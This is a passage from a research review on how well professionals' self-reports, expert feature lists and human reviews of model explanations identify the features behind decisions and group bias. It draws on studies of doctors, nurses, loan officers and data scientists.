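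Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings. Their guesses were about as accurate as the readers' accounts and correlated with them at 0.77 to 0.99. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups used the same common-sense theories, which happen to be right about intelligence. If so, an auditor learns little more from a recruiter's explanation than from a stranger's guess.

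The experiment supports less than that. Each correlation rests on only five points, the averages for five details. Each woman judged only one applicant, so nobody could work out what had influenced any individual woman. Critics later reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that participants did have some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson themselves acknowledged that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports.

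They predicted that professionals such as university admissions officers would describe their own decision weights accurately, and the Plymouth study helps to test this. Most of the studies in the 1971 review had found at least some match between stated and fitted weights, which they put down to training. Stockbrokers and clinicians learn explicit rules about what should count, so they can recite the rules and be roughly right. But this works only if people follow the rules they recite. The Plymouth doctors knew the risk factors for heart disease and named them, yet for most of those factors the regression found a significant weight in fewer than a quarter of the doctors. Evans and colleagues suggest that weighing so many risks at once was too hard. In that situation, training makes experts more likely to cite the accepted factors but doesn't make their accounts of their decisions more accurate.

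Nisbett and Wilson proposed a control that would suit an audit. Before showing experts any cases, the auditor would ask them what weights they were taught to use, or what weights a typical colleague uses. If those answers predict the fitted weights as well as the experts' accounts of their own decisions do, the accounts add no information.

### The case that people do know

Some researchers suspected that people know their own weights but are bad at putting numbers on them. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty tested this by asking people to pick out the policy fitted to their own judgements from a set that included other people's, and many could. When Harries and colleagues tried a similar test on 32 GPs, the doctors recognised the weights produced by the regression as well as the weights they had stated, which is some evidence of insight. But in the 1995 thesis, Harries also examined whether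 doctors have insight they cannot state, and rejected the idea.

The strongest evidence for self-insight comes from five studies by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), described in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. The studies included 1,144 people in the United States. Of these, 723 each made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, with nine features listed for each option. They then said how much they had cared about each feature and what method they had used to choose.

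Morris and colleagues objected that earlier studies of such choices had assumed everyone weighs all the features and adds them up. People often take shortcuts. They may base their decision on a single feature, or count every feature they care about equally. They may also note which option is better on a feature but ignore by how much. The researchers combined these shortcuts into five alternative methods, then fitted these and the full weighted sum to each person's choices. Only 40% of people used the full weighted sum.

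Fitting the wrong model can make people seem mistaken about their own decisions when they are right. Suppose a loan officer approves applicants only if their income is above the median and they have lived at their address for at least a year, and 5% of applicants fail the address condition. Failing either condition means rejection, so the officer would be right to call both decisive. But if income and time at address are unrelated, a linear regression on the two conditions gives income a standardised weight of 0.95 and address 0.22, because so few applicants fail the address condition. A researcher would conclude that the officer had greatly overstated the importance of address.

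With the better models, people's reports closely matched their fitted weights. The table gives average correlations. The observers in the last row watched all 100 of someone else's choices and tried to work out that person's weights, with a cash bonus for accuracy.

| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who made choices | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Leaving out people who used a single feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
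| Each person's three most important features only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Observers | 0.63 | not tested | 0.32 |

The second row matters because about half of the people choosing homes used only one feature, which is easy to report. The third row addresses the possibility that people knew only which features they had ignored. The observers' results are evidence against the claim that people explain their own choices the way a stranger would. Morris and colleagues concede that people might still have relied on memories of past choices or private theories about their own tastes, but people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

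The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 decision scientists, whose average prediction for the correlation was 0.44. Three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. People were less good at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% identified it fully, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. The specialists' average prediction for this, 36%, was almost exactly right for the home studies.

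The criticism of linear models does not refute the findings on doctors. Harries tested whether the doctors' apparent lack of insight was an artefact of linear modelling, and rejected that explanation too. The newer models assume that features don't interact, so they would also misdescribe the officer with the one-year rule. This is a serious problem for an audit of feature pairs, because professional skill may lie partly in such rules. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, a study of one stockbroker, Slovic describes experts as people who must adjust their reading of one fact in light of others. Dhami and Mumpower report that Hammond came to regret emphasising regression so heavily, since the lens model does not require it.

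### From choosing a film to judging an applicant

These encouraging results may carry over only partly to caseworkers and recruiters. The participants in Morris and colleagues' studies were members of the public choosing for themselves. They saw nine labelled features in a table, were told at the outset to pay attention to how they were choosing, and answered questions straight after the last choice. An auditor may ask a caseworker about decisions made months ago, based on a thick file and a conversation. Nisbett and Wilson expected accounts to become more stereotyped with time, as people forget the details and fall back on what usually explains such a decision. The film result is probably a better guide than the home results, since only 15% of people choosing films relied on a single feature, but even that task was far tidier than most casework.

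Someone choosing a film also has nothing to justify, whereas a recruiter has to consider an employer, official criteria and the law. Morris and colleagues warn that participants making choices about other people may prefer not to know about their biases, or may know and not say. None of the features in their studies was a protected attribute of a person. The Plymouth cases did include sex and age, and the doctors claimed to use both more often than the regressions could confirm. But both affect the risk of heart disease, so the doctors had good reason to mention them. The finding that professionals' denials are usually true comes from this setting, where nobody needed to lie, and may not apply to a recruiter who marks women down and wants to hide it.

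Averages also hide large differences between people. In the 2025 studies, individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. The researchers could not predict it from reasoning ability, attention, experience or people's own ratings of how introspective they were. An auditor therefore can't identify the experts whose self-reports are reliable by their years in the job or their confidence in their own introspection.

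It is safer to run the policy-capturing exercise on the decision-makers themselves and use the interview to ask for their reasons. The auditor then has to choose between realistic cases and clear results. In real files, features such as income and postcode are correlated, which makes their weights hard to separate. Invented cases can remove these correlations, but some of the combinations will look odd. Hancock and colleagues generated 81 cases and discarded 41 because they were implausible or described a healthy person. Brunswik insisted that a study's cases should resemble those in the setting it is meant to describe, but according to Dhami and Mumpower, few researchers have managed this.

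Protected attributes need extra care because a recruiter who sees a line for "sex" on a hundred forms in a row will guess what the exercise is for. The auditor can avoid this by showing each recruiter only one version of an application, as Nisbett and Bellows did with their counsellor, and varying the applicant's sex between recruiters. Comparing the ratings then shows the average effect of sex across the group, but not which recruiters were influenced by it.

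## Do experts know which features predict real outcomes?

An auditor who asks a loan officer which features matter often wants to know what predicts repayment, rather than how the officer makes decisions. If a feature predicts repayment, the lender may be able to justify using it. To answer well, the officer must know which features are related to repayment, whether each one raises or lowers the chance of it, and how strong each relationship is.

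Mistakes in some of these skills matter much more than mistakes in others. In the loan example, the correlations with repayment were 0.25 for income, 0.10 for years at address, 0.05 for postcode and 0.30 for age. Suppose the lender standardises the four features and they are uncorrelated with each other. A score that gives each feature a weight w then has a correlation with repayment of Σwr / √Σw², where r is that feature's correlation with repayment.

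| How the lender builds the score | Correlation with repayment |
|---|---|
| Best possible weights | 0.41 |
| Equal weights | 0.35 |
| The lender's stated weights (40%, 30%, 20%, 10%) | 0.31 |
| Equal weights, leaving out age | 0.23 |
| Equal weights, with age in the wrong direction | 0.05 |

The lender's chosen weights do slightly worse than equal weights. Leaving out age reduces the accuracy of the equal-weight score by a third, and getting age's direction wrong removes almost all of it. An expert who is bad at judging the strength of features could therefore still be very useful if they list the right features and get their directions right.

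### Good at choosing, bad at combining

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) argued that experts know which features to look for and whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome, but are poor at combining this information. That makes his paper the best argument for letting experts draw up an auditor's list of features.

His main evidence compares people's predictions with those of simple formulas that use the same features. For each study, Dawes and Corrigan generated 10,000 sets of random weights, fixing only whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction. They also tried equal weights, and regression weights fitted to some cases and applied to others. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the real outcome.

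| Prediction | People's own judgement | Random weights, on average | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, by 29 clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, by 80 graduate students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, by 41 graduate students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Lecturers' later ratings of students, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

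Even random weights beat the people in every row. Equal weights also beat regression in three of the four rows. Regression was clearly ahead in the first study, which had 861 patients and 11 features, while the studies of grades had only 90 students and 10 features. Dawes says that regression needs about 15 to 20 cases per feature before it overtakes equal weights. The committee's figure of 0.19 is less certain than the others because it is based on only 23 students.

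Equal weights work because most sensible sets of weights produce similar scores. Suppose X and Y are uncorrelated, standardised features. One person scores applicants by 2X + Y and another by X + 2Y. They disagree about which feature matters more, but their scores still have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes uses the term "flat maximum" to describe how little accuracy changes as the weights vary near their best values.

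But the table doesn't show that experts choose features well, because the researchers had supplied the features and fixed their directions in advance. Two other studies that Dawes describes are more relevant. In one, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features for each and rated how severe the disease was. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long patients survived. A regression on the recorded features did predict survival, so the doctors had identified useful features but combined them badly in their ratings.

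In the other study, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios that the officers had asked for. They classified 74% of the firms correctly on average. The ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80% correctly by itself, and only nine officers did better.

Dawes's argument also depends on higher values of each feature always predicting a better outcome, or always a worse one, whatever the values of the other features. This condition can fail when two features interact. In the earlier loan example, approval rates rose with age among men and fell with age among women. If repayment followed the same pattern, an expert could not give a single direction for age, and a score that gave age the same weight for everyone would be wrong for one sex.

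Wrong weights also do more damage to an audit than to a prediction. Suppose women are one within-sex standard deviation below men on X and level with them on Y. The score 2X + Y puts women 0.89 standard deviations behind, while X + 2Y puts them 0.45 behind. The two scores may predict repayment about equally well, yet the first shows twice the group gap of the second.

### How closely people's weights match reality

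Many researchers have measured both how people weigh features and how those features relate to the real outcome, using the lens model. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. (The version in a psychology journal, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), counts 249 tasks.) They broke down accuracy with an equation from the 1960s:

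accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C√((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

Accuracy is the correlation between judgements and outcomes. Rₑ is how well a weighted sum of the features can predict the outcome. Rₛ measures the person's consistency, which is how well another weighted sum of the features can reproduce their judgements. G, or matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two sums, so it is 1 if the person's weights are proportional to the weights that best predict the outcome. C reflects anything that affects both the judgements and the outcomes but is left out of the two sums, such as a feature the researchers didn't record.

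Average accuracy was 0.55, which is fairly good. Matching averaged 0.81, consistency 0.80 and predictability 0.79, so people lost about as much accuracy through inconsistency as through wrong weights. Using a formula to apply each person's own weights consistently would have raised average accuracy to 0.64. The studies mixed novices with experts, and many of the tasks were laboratory exercises.

The average matching of 0.81 is about what the two people with opposite views of X and Y would score against each other, so someone could reach it while being wrong about which of two features matters more. Matching averaged 0.88 with two or three features and 0.71 with more than three. Most files that a lender or recruiter reads contain many more features than that.

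One result supports experts as a source of features. C averaged 0.13 in tasks where people had to find the relevant information themselves, compared with 0.03 where researchers gave them the features. Karelaia and Hogarth take this as a sign that people were using information the researchers had left out of their models. An auditor who looks only at recorded features would miss this kind of information, so asking experts what else they notice is worthwhile.

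In *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, Hogarth and Karelaia (2006) asked how much a person needs to know about feature weights to choose the better of two options. A full weighted sum requires exact weights. "Take-the-best", which decides on the most predictive feature that separates the options, requires only their order of importance. Equal weighting requires neither, and neither does a rule that picks the first option favoured by two features. People who tried to weigh everything generally did worse than the simple rule that suited the task, unless they were unusually accurate and consistent. But somebody has to know which simple rule suits the task. The rules disagreed in 8% to 30% of the cases examined, and an auditor would want to know whether those cases mostly affect one group.

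### What nurses watch and what harms patients

A study of nurses gives an example of matching for individual features. In *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, Yang and Thompson (2016) asked 34 experienced nurses and 63 student nurses to judge from five vital signs whether each of 25 patients was at risk of sudden deterioration. The cases came from real hospital records, which showed who had gone into intensive care, needed resuscitation or died.

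The researchers took the absolute value of each sign's correlation with a nurse's judgements and divided it by the sum of all five absolute values. They did the same for the real outcomes. The table gives the median across all 97 participants.

| Vital sign | Relative weight in nurses' judgements | Relative weight in patients' outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 0.275 | 0.320 |
| Heart rate | 0.265 | 0.248 |
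| Level of consciousness | 0.245 | 0.301 |
| Temperature | 0.149 | 0.052 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.057 | 0.079 |

The nurses gave most weight to the three signs that mattered most. Their main mistake was giving temperature nearly three times the weight it had in the outcomes. Temperature's weight hardly changed when the nurses saw the same patients again on a life-size simulator with a bedside monitor. The method may overstate how much the nurses relied on temperature. Temperature did not improve predictions of their judgements once the model included heart rate, breathing rate and consciousness, so it may have correlated with the judgements partly because it varied with those signs.

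Experience did not consistently improve the weight given to each sign. On the paper cases, the experienced nurses, who had worked for 12 years on average, gave consciousness more weight than students did (0.259 against 0.240), which was closer to the outcomes. But they gave breathing rate less weight (0.247 against 0.278), which was further away. National guidance had already selected the five signs, so the study does not show whether nurses would have named them unprompted. It also could not detect whether a nurse read a sign in the wrong direction, because the calculation ignored direction.

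### Relationships that do not exist

Experts can also name features that have no relationship with the outcome. In a classic 1967 study, the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinical psychologists about a test in which a patient draws people and the clinician looks for signs of the patient's personality in the drawings (reviewed in Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015, *Illusory Correlation*). 91% said that unusual eyes indicate suspiciousness, and 82% said that a large head indicates intelligence. Many earlier studies had found no such relationships.

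The Chapmans then showed students drawings, each randomly paired with two statements about the person who had supposedly made it, such as that the man was suspicious of other people. When asked which signs went with which traits, the students reported the same relationships as the clinicians. Since the students could not have learned these from the drawings, they must have relied on what seemed to go together, such as suspicion with eyes and intelligence with heads. A second experiment in 1969, using inkblots, had the same result.

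The experiments show that people with no clinical experience can form the same false belief that most of a profession holds. Shared intuition, as well as shared training, may therefore explain why experts agree. The experiments don't directly show clinicians misreading data, because only the students saw the random pairings.

Training may not help. In a 1976 study by Dowling and Graham, students looked at descriptions of behaviour paired with scales from a widely used personality questionnaire. Each behaviour appeared equally often with every scale. Undergraduates still reported a relationship for six of the ten behaviours, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire did so for nine.

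Watts and colleagues attribute such errors partly to which cases people remember. Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers. Of the 300 who moved house recently, 30 default, and of the 700 who did not, 70 default. The default rate is 10% in both groups, so knowing who moved doesn't help the lender predict default. But an officer who expects movers to default will remember the 30 who did. To see that moving and default are unrelated, the officer would also have to keep track of the 270 movers who repaid and the 700 borrowers who did not move.

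Normal feedback may not correct an expert's mistaken belief about which features predict outcomes. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects certain customers to tip badly, serves them with less care, and gets a bad tip. A lender who turns down recent movers never finds out how many would have repaid.

These findings weaken the case for the intuition-based "qualitative variable review" that Black and colleagues found at US lenders. A feature can seem related to creditworthiness for the same reason that eyes seem related to suspicion. Watts and colleagues also attribute many racial stereotypes to illusory correlation, since people may remember bad behaviour better when a member of a certain group is responsible. Staff who hold such a stereotype could approve a proxy because it fits what they believe about the group.

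The Chapmans' work does not show how often experts make this mistake, because they chose tests with little scientific support and signs with strong verbal associations to the traits. A loan officer who says that income predicts repayment has much better grounds than a clinician who says that the way a patient draws eyes reveals suspiciousness.

### Choosing from thousands of features

A more direct test of experts' lists came from the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their families. One outcome was material hardship, such as not being able to afford food. Entrants had thousands of survey answers about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine, but data on only about 4,000 families. When features outnumber cases, a model can easily fit chance patterns that don't hold for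 new cases, so advice on which features to keep should have been especially useful.

One group of entrants asked both experts and lay people how important different features were to different outcomes, then turned the answers into scores. They tried fitting a model without the features that people had not considered important, giving the model the scores as additional information, and doing both.

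Cutting the data down to the features that people had chosen made the predictions worse. Individual models that used the scores also did marginally worse than models that did not. The researchers thought other ways of using human knowledge might still improve predictions.

This is evidence against relying on people to narrow down a long list of features, which is close to what an auditor asks of an expert. One possible reason is that many features each carry a little information, and people name only the obvious ones. According to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020), the team that best predicted material hardship chose its features statistically, using LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of less useful features to zero, and ended up with 339.

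But expert researchers had already designed the surveys around what they thought mattered in children's lives, so the entrants were making a second selection from the experts' list. The experiment shows that this second selection lost information, although it does not show that a survey designed without experts would have done as well.

In the same competition, the organisers also compared the entries with a simple regression on four features picked by a single specialist. It did surprisingly well, and the best entries beat it only modestly. A few well-chosen features captured most of what anyone could predict, although cutting the list reduced accuracy somewhat.

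Nobody predicted these outcomes well, which limits what we can learn about experts from the competition. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 484 outcomes from the same survey at age 15. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and selected one. Across outcomes, the selected model explained a median of 3% of the variation in families not in its training data. For 31% of outcomes, it did no better than predicting the average for everyone.

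Cantrell and colleagues also compared each selected model with a regression on the single feature most closely associated with the outcome. The median improvement was one percentage point overall and six points among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the models typically explained 35% of the variation. Newer methods might do better than the standard ones they used, but this evidence suggests that neither an expert nor a computer could have produced a list of features that predicted most of these outcomes well.

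The exception was height, where adding one feature based on common knowledge matched the result of the whole search. Sex was the best single predictor of a teenager's measured height, explaining 33% of the variation. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at age nine by hand, the two features together explained 62%, the same as the model selected from thousands.

### When a misjudged feature does harm

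An expert may name a relevant feature and then rely on it too much. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, worked out when a person would predict better by ignoring the feature. They imagine a doctor who estimates a patient's risk from independent, standardised test results. A test has a true weight a, but the doctor believes its weight is h.

If the doctor ignores the test, the prediction misses a × x, where x is the result. The average of x² is 1, so the squared error grows by a² on average. If the doctor uses the test, the prediction is off by (a − h) × x, which adds (a − h)². Using the test therefore helps only if

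(a − h)² < a², which simplifies to h² < 2ah.

If the true weight a is positive, this means that the doctor's believed weight h must also be positive and less than 2a. A doctor who has the direction right can underrate a feature by any amount without making it worse than useless.

In an example from Noti and colleagues, one test has a true weight of 0.1 and the doctor believes it is 0.15. Using the test adds an error of (0.1 − 0.15)² = 0.0025, while ignoring it adds 0.1² = 0.01, so the doctor should use it despite overrating it by half. The most informative test available has a true weight of 0.3, but the doctor believes it is 0.8. Using that test adds an error of 0.25, while ignoring it adds 0.09, so the doctor would do better without it.

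The third test in the example has a weight of 0.2, which the doctor judges correctly. The total error is 0.14 with no tests and 0.2525 with all three, so giving this doctor every relevant test makes the predictions worse. Giving the doctor only the two tests they understand reasonably well lowers the error to 0.0925.

Withholding the misjudged test also stops the doctor from learning about it. If using the test once is enough to learn its true weight, ordering all three tests leads to less total error by the third patient (0.2525, compared with 0.2725 for the two familiar tests alone). Loan officers have less chance to learn this way because they may wait years to see who repays.

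The nurses in the study gave temperature 2.9 times its weight in the outcomes, so it would fail the test, which requires less than twice the true weight. The other four vital signs would pass easily. This comparison is only suggestive, because vital signs are not independent and the study measured relative weights.

Correlation between features changes the limit. Suppose a loan officer uses feature 1 but ignores feature 2, which has correlation ρ with feature 1. By the same algebra, if a₁ + ρa₂ is positive, using feature 1 helps when h lies between 0 and 2(a₁ + ρa₂). With a₁ = 0.1, a₂ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the upper limit rises from 0.2 to 0.5, because feature 1 now partly stands in for the feature the officer ignores. Even a feature with no weight of its own can improve the prediction in this way. An expert who finds such a feature useful for prediction is right, but could easily mistake it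 for a cause.

The limit applies to predictions of an amount, such as a probability of default. A ranking depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so multiplying all of them by ten would not change the order of the applicants, though it would make the predicted amounts wrong.

An auditor can avoid most of this harm by asking the expert only to name features, then measuring their weights in the data. If the expert overrates a feature, the auditor loses some time measuring it but will see that it matters less than the expert thought. This method doesn't correct for features the expert never mentions, because the auditor won't measure them.

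## Can people reviewing a model spot the features that make it unfair?

An auditor with access to a model can check it directly instead of relying on people's beliefs about what drives decisions or repayment. They can compare its results for different groups and use software that displays how much each feature contributed to a prediction. To test how well people do this, researchers have built models with a known bias or fault and asked people to review them. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and used the displays available then. Results for members of the public may not hold for data scientists, who know more about models, or for recruiters, who know more about hiring.

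### Bias that people can see

Members of the public can often tell that a model is unfair when it openly uses a protected attribute. For *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) recruited 160 American online workers to judge a model that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. About half judged a model trained on COMPAS data from Florida, which had a known racial bias. The others judged a model trained on the same data, adjusted to reduce this bias, which changed the model's weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036. Each worker reviewed six defendants and rated the fairness of each prediction from 1 to 7.

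On average, the workers rated the adjusted model as fairer. They also gave lower fairness ratings to predictions that would have changed if the defendant's race had been different. They were better at telling these predictions from the others when the explanation listed which changes would have reversed the prediction than when it listed each feature's general influence.

But this depended on what the workers thought about using race. The roughly one third who considered it fair or were neutral did not rate the original model as less fair than the adjusted one. The study had only about 20 workers for each combination of model and explanation, so the details are uncertain, but it suggests that an auditor who considers a feature legitimate may see its effect and not report it.

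People may also judge a model by the features they see rather than by its results. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) ran an online experiment in which people read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Two models gave identical recommendations, with errors that followed gender stereotypes, but one model's display highlighted gendered words and the other's highlighted words relevant to the job.

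Participants who saw gendered words thought the model was less fair and overrode it more often, but they were no better at telling its wrong recommendations from its correct ones. Participants who saw job-related words made decisions that reinforced the stereotypes. An auditor who reacted the same way might approve a model because its features looked relevant, even though its results were just as unequal as those of a model that looked sexist.

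### Bias through a proxy

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people can also notice bias that works through a proxy. They asked 350 people in the United States to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. The loans came from a real lending website, but the researchers invented each applicant's gender and university. They assigned genders so that men had repaid more often than women. Among the universities, only the women's colleges were strongly associated with gender.

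Participants saw five ordinary features, the model's prediction, and either the applicant's gender or their university. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction.

After judging ten applicants, participants rated how fair the model was to different genders. The researchers then told all participants that the model had favoured men, and showed some of them how strongly each university was associated with women or men. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The table shows the statistically significant changes. "More equal" means that participants' approval rates for women and men moved closer together.

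| What the researchers added | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Charts only | Lower fairness ratings, less equal decisions | Less equal decisions |
| News of the bias, without charts | No change | No change |
| News of the bias and the universities' links with gender, without charts | Not tested | Lower fairness ratings |
| News of the bias, with charts | No change | Lower fairness ratings, more equal decisions |
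| News of the bias and the universities' links with gender, with charts | Not tested | Lower fairness ratings, more equal decisions |

The charts alone helped people notice bias only when the model used gender itself. When it used the applicant's university instead, the chart showed that attending a women's college counted against an applicant, but some participants took this to mean that the college was bad. One wrote, "The applicant didn't go to a good college". To recognise university as a proxy for gender, they needed to know both that the model penalised certain colleges and that those colleges were for women.

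Without charts, telling participants about the universities' links with gender made them rate the model as less fair but did not make their decisions more equal. With charts, it led them to approve more women. Participants also improved somewhat when the researchers told them only about the bias and gave a general warning about proxies. Even with this help, some forgot which colleges were for women, and others agreed with the model anyway.

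The charts alone also made people's decisions less equal, even when they noticed the bias. Participants who had both charts and disclosures did not make significantly more equal decisions than those who had neither. The disclosures seem to have mostly undone the harm from the charts.

University should have been easy to identify as a proxy. It was one of only six features shown, and its association with gender was at least 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most 0.08 for the other features. But the participants were predicting repayment, and nobody had asked them to look for bias in the first round. Those who saw university could not see gender, so they could not compare approval rates for men and women. An auditor without records of gender would have much the same problem. Every participant learned about the bias before the second round, so practice may also explain some of the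 improvement in that round.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants had similar trouble with a model that identified dog breeds but had learned to rely on the photographs' backgrounds. They saw maps showing which parts of each picture influenced the model, yet their opinions on whether it was ready to sell varied widely.

### What HR staff and job seekers found

There is less evidence on people who know the field where a model is used. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers on FairAware, a dashboard that shows whether software for suggesting vacancies treats groups equally. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates with seven attributes, including age, gender and work experience. They planted several biases based on interviews with HR employees, such as giving women and people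 aged 54 or over two fewer skills on average. The software suggested a vacancy when a candidate's skills matched it closely enough.

Each participant chose an attribute and was asked to name the group that fared worst on it. Of the 70 participants, 42 were right. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the attribute ("gender") instead of the group ("female"). The other 14 answers were wrong. Eight of these were too vague, four named the wrong group, one named a fairness metric and one was "I don't know". Among the 46 people who named a specific group, only four picked the wrong one.

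This is good evidence that people without technical training can use such a tool, but the task was narrow. The dashboard had already calculated a fairness score for every group, and its home page showed the three groups with the most bias. Participants also chose which attribute to look at, so the study did not test whether they would choose the one with the largest gap.

Participants also didn't need to find the responsible feature to name the group. In the loan example, an auditor could correctly report that women score 8 points lower without knowing that years at address produces 6 of those points. In FairAware, women received fewer suggestions because they had fewer skills, and skills were not among the seven attributes. A participant could correctly answer "women" without knowing that skills caused the difference.

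Another task came closer to testing this. Participants had to name another attribute that might have influenced the bias and explain how they knew. Only ten used the page designed for this, which showed how the attributes were connected. Verheyden and colleagues do not report how many answers were correct.

Many participants misunderstood the numbers on the dashboard. The median score on a test about the metrics was 40% before the tasks and 43% afterwards. One metric was the impact ratio, which divides a group's rate of receiving suggestions by that of the most favoured group. Before the tasks, 40 participants chose its correct definition from a list, but 16 of them scored zero when asked to explain it in their own words.

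Better understanding did not make people more likely to find the right group. Participants who spent longer on the task did better, as did younger ones. HR employees did no better than job seekers, and their years of experience made no difference. But the candidates were invented, so HR employees had little chance to use what they knew about real applicants.

People familiar with fairness metrics were more likely to feel they understood the dashboard, with a correlation of 0.51, but the correlation between familiarity and test scores was only 0.20. An organisation that picks reviewers by how comfortable they seem with the metrics may therefore get confident reviewers who misread them.

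### Data scientists and planted faults

Data scientists know much more about models, but in experiments they have also missed faults. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company review a model that predicted whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. Each used one of two common tools. One displayed a GAM, a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The other used SHAP, which divides the credit for each prediction among the features.

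Participants identified, on average, about 2.5 of the six problems the researchers asked about. Two of the problems called for general caution. Ten people doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work well today, and eight recognised that 20 wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model. The other four problems were in the data itself, and far fewer people noticed them.

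| Problem in the data | Data scientists who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| 10% of high earners had their age replaced with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Two features recorded the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 |

Together, the data scientists noticed these four problems 11 times out of a possible 44, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. On average, they rated their confidence that they understood the displays at 5.6 out of 7. One saw that being 38 had the strongest positive influence on predicted income, did not know why, and decided that it "makes sense".

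The duplicated education feature is especially relevant to fairness audits. When two features contain the same information, a model can rely partly on each, so each looks less important than the two are together. If a lender records the same proxy twice, an auditor who examines only the highest-ranked features might miss it.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw displays with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, which suggests they noticed something odd. But they were about as confident in the explanations as the others were, and they considered the model about as ready for use. Roughly two thirds of all respondents thought it was ready.

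Only 1.9% of respondents could accurately explain what the scores in the overall ranking of features meant. One respondent looked at the top features and concluded that ethnicity and gender had little effect on the model. Even if that were true, the model could still be biased through a proxy for either one. Respondents with more experience of machine learning read the displays more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

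Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, found even lower detection rates among 21 people, two thirds of them computer science students. They reviewed a model of Californian house prices using SHAP and LIME, which explains a model by approximating it with a simpler one. Weber altered the income figures in some records with high house prices. He also swapped the labels of longitude, one of the most important features, and the number of households, one of the least important. The swap made the model appear to rely heavily on latitude but hardly at all on longitude, which makes little sense because both are needed to identify a location.

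Two people found a fault with SHAP and one with LIME. Participants also ranked the three most important features, which is close to what an auditor has to do, but Weber does not report how accurate their rankings were. The study included only seven professionals, so its results are better evidence about beginners.

Displays can even make reviewers less accurate. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 119 machine learning practitioners. Those with ready-made charts spent a fifth as long on the task as those without, and their answers about the data and model were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem. Participants who were more sceptical and less confident tended to answer more accurately. In an earlier large experiment, *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*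 (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) also found that such displays helped people only marginally and sometimes led to worse decisions.

The success of people who spent longer with FairAware fits this pattern. Auditors may do better if they explore the data before looking at a ranking of features.

Newer evidence is somewhat more encouraging. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, gave 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists SHAP charts for a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. On ten questions about the data and model, novices got 80.9% right and experts 74.2%. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that expertise helped. Novices studied all the charts, while experts skimmed them for information about their own hypotheses. Nobody in the study, including the experts, was over 30.

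Answering questions about a chart is also easier than finding a fault that nobody has mentioned. The results come from people working without AI assistance. Naqvi and colleagues discarded their first round of recruits after finding that most knew less than their test scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. Auditors who can use these tools might do better or worse.

### No direct test of auditors

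None of these experiments asked auditors to choose the features that contribute most to a group gap and then compared their choices with a measured ranking. A limited search found no experiment that did, for either single features or pairs. The case against auditors is therefore largely inferred from related tasks, in which members of the public missed a proxy while judging loans, HR staff and job seekers misread fairness metrics, and data scientists overlooked faults in data. These results give reason to doubt that auditors choose features well, but they don't show how often professional auditors choose the wrong ones.

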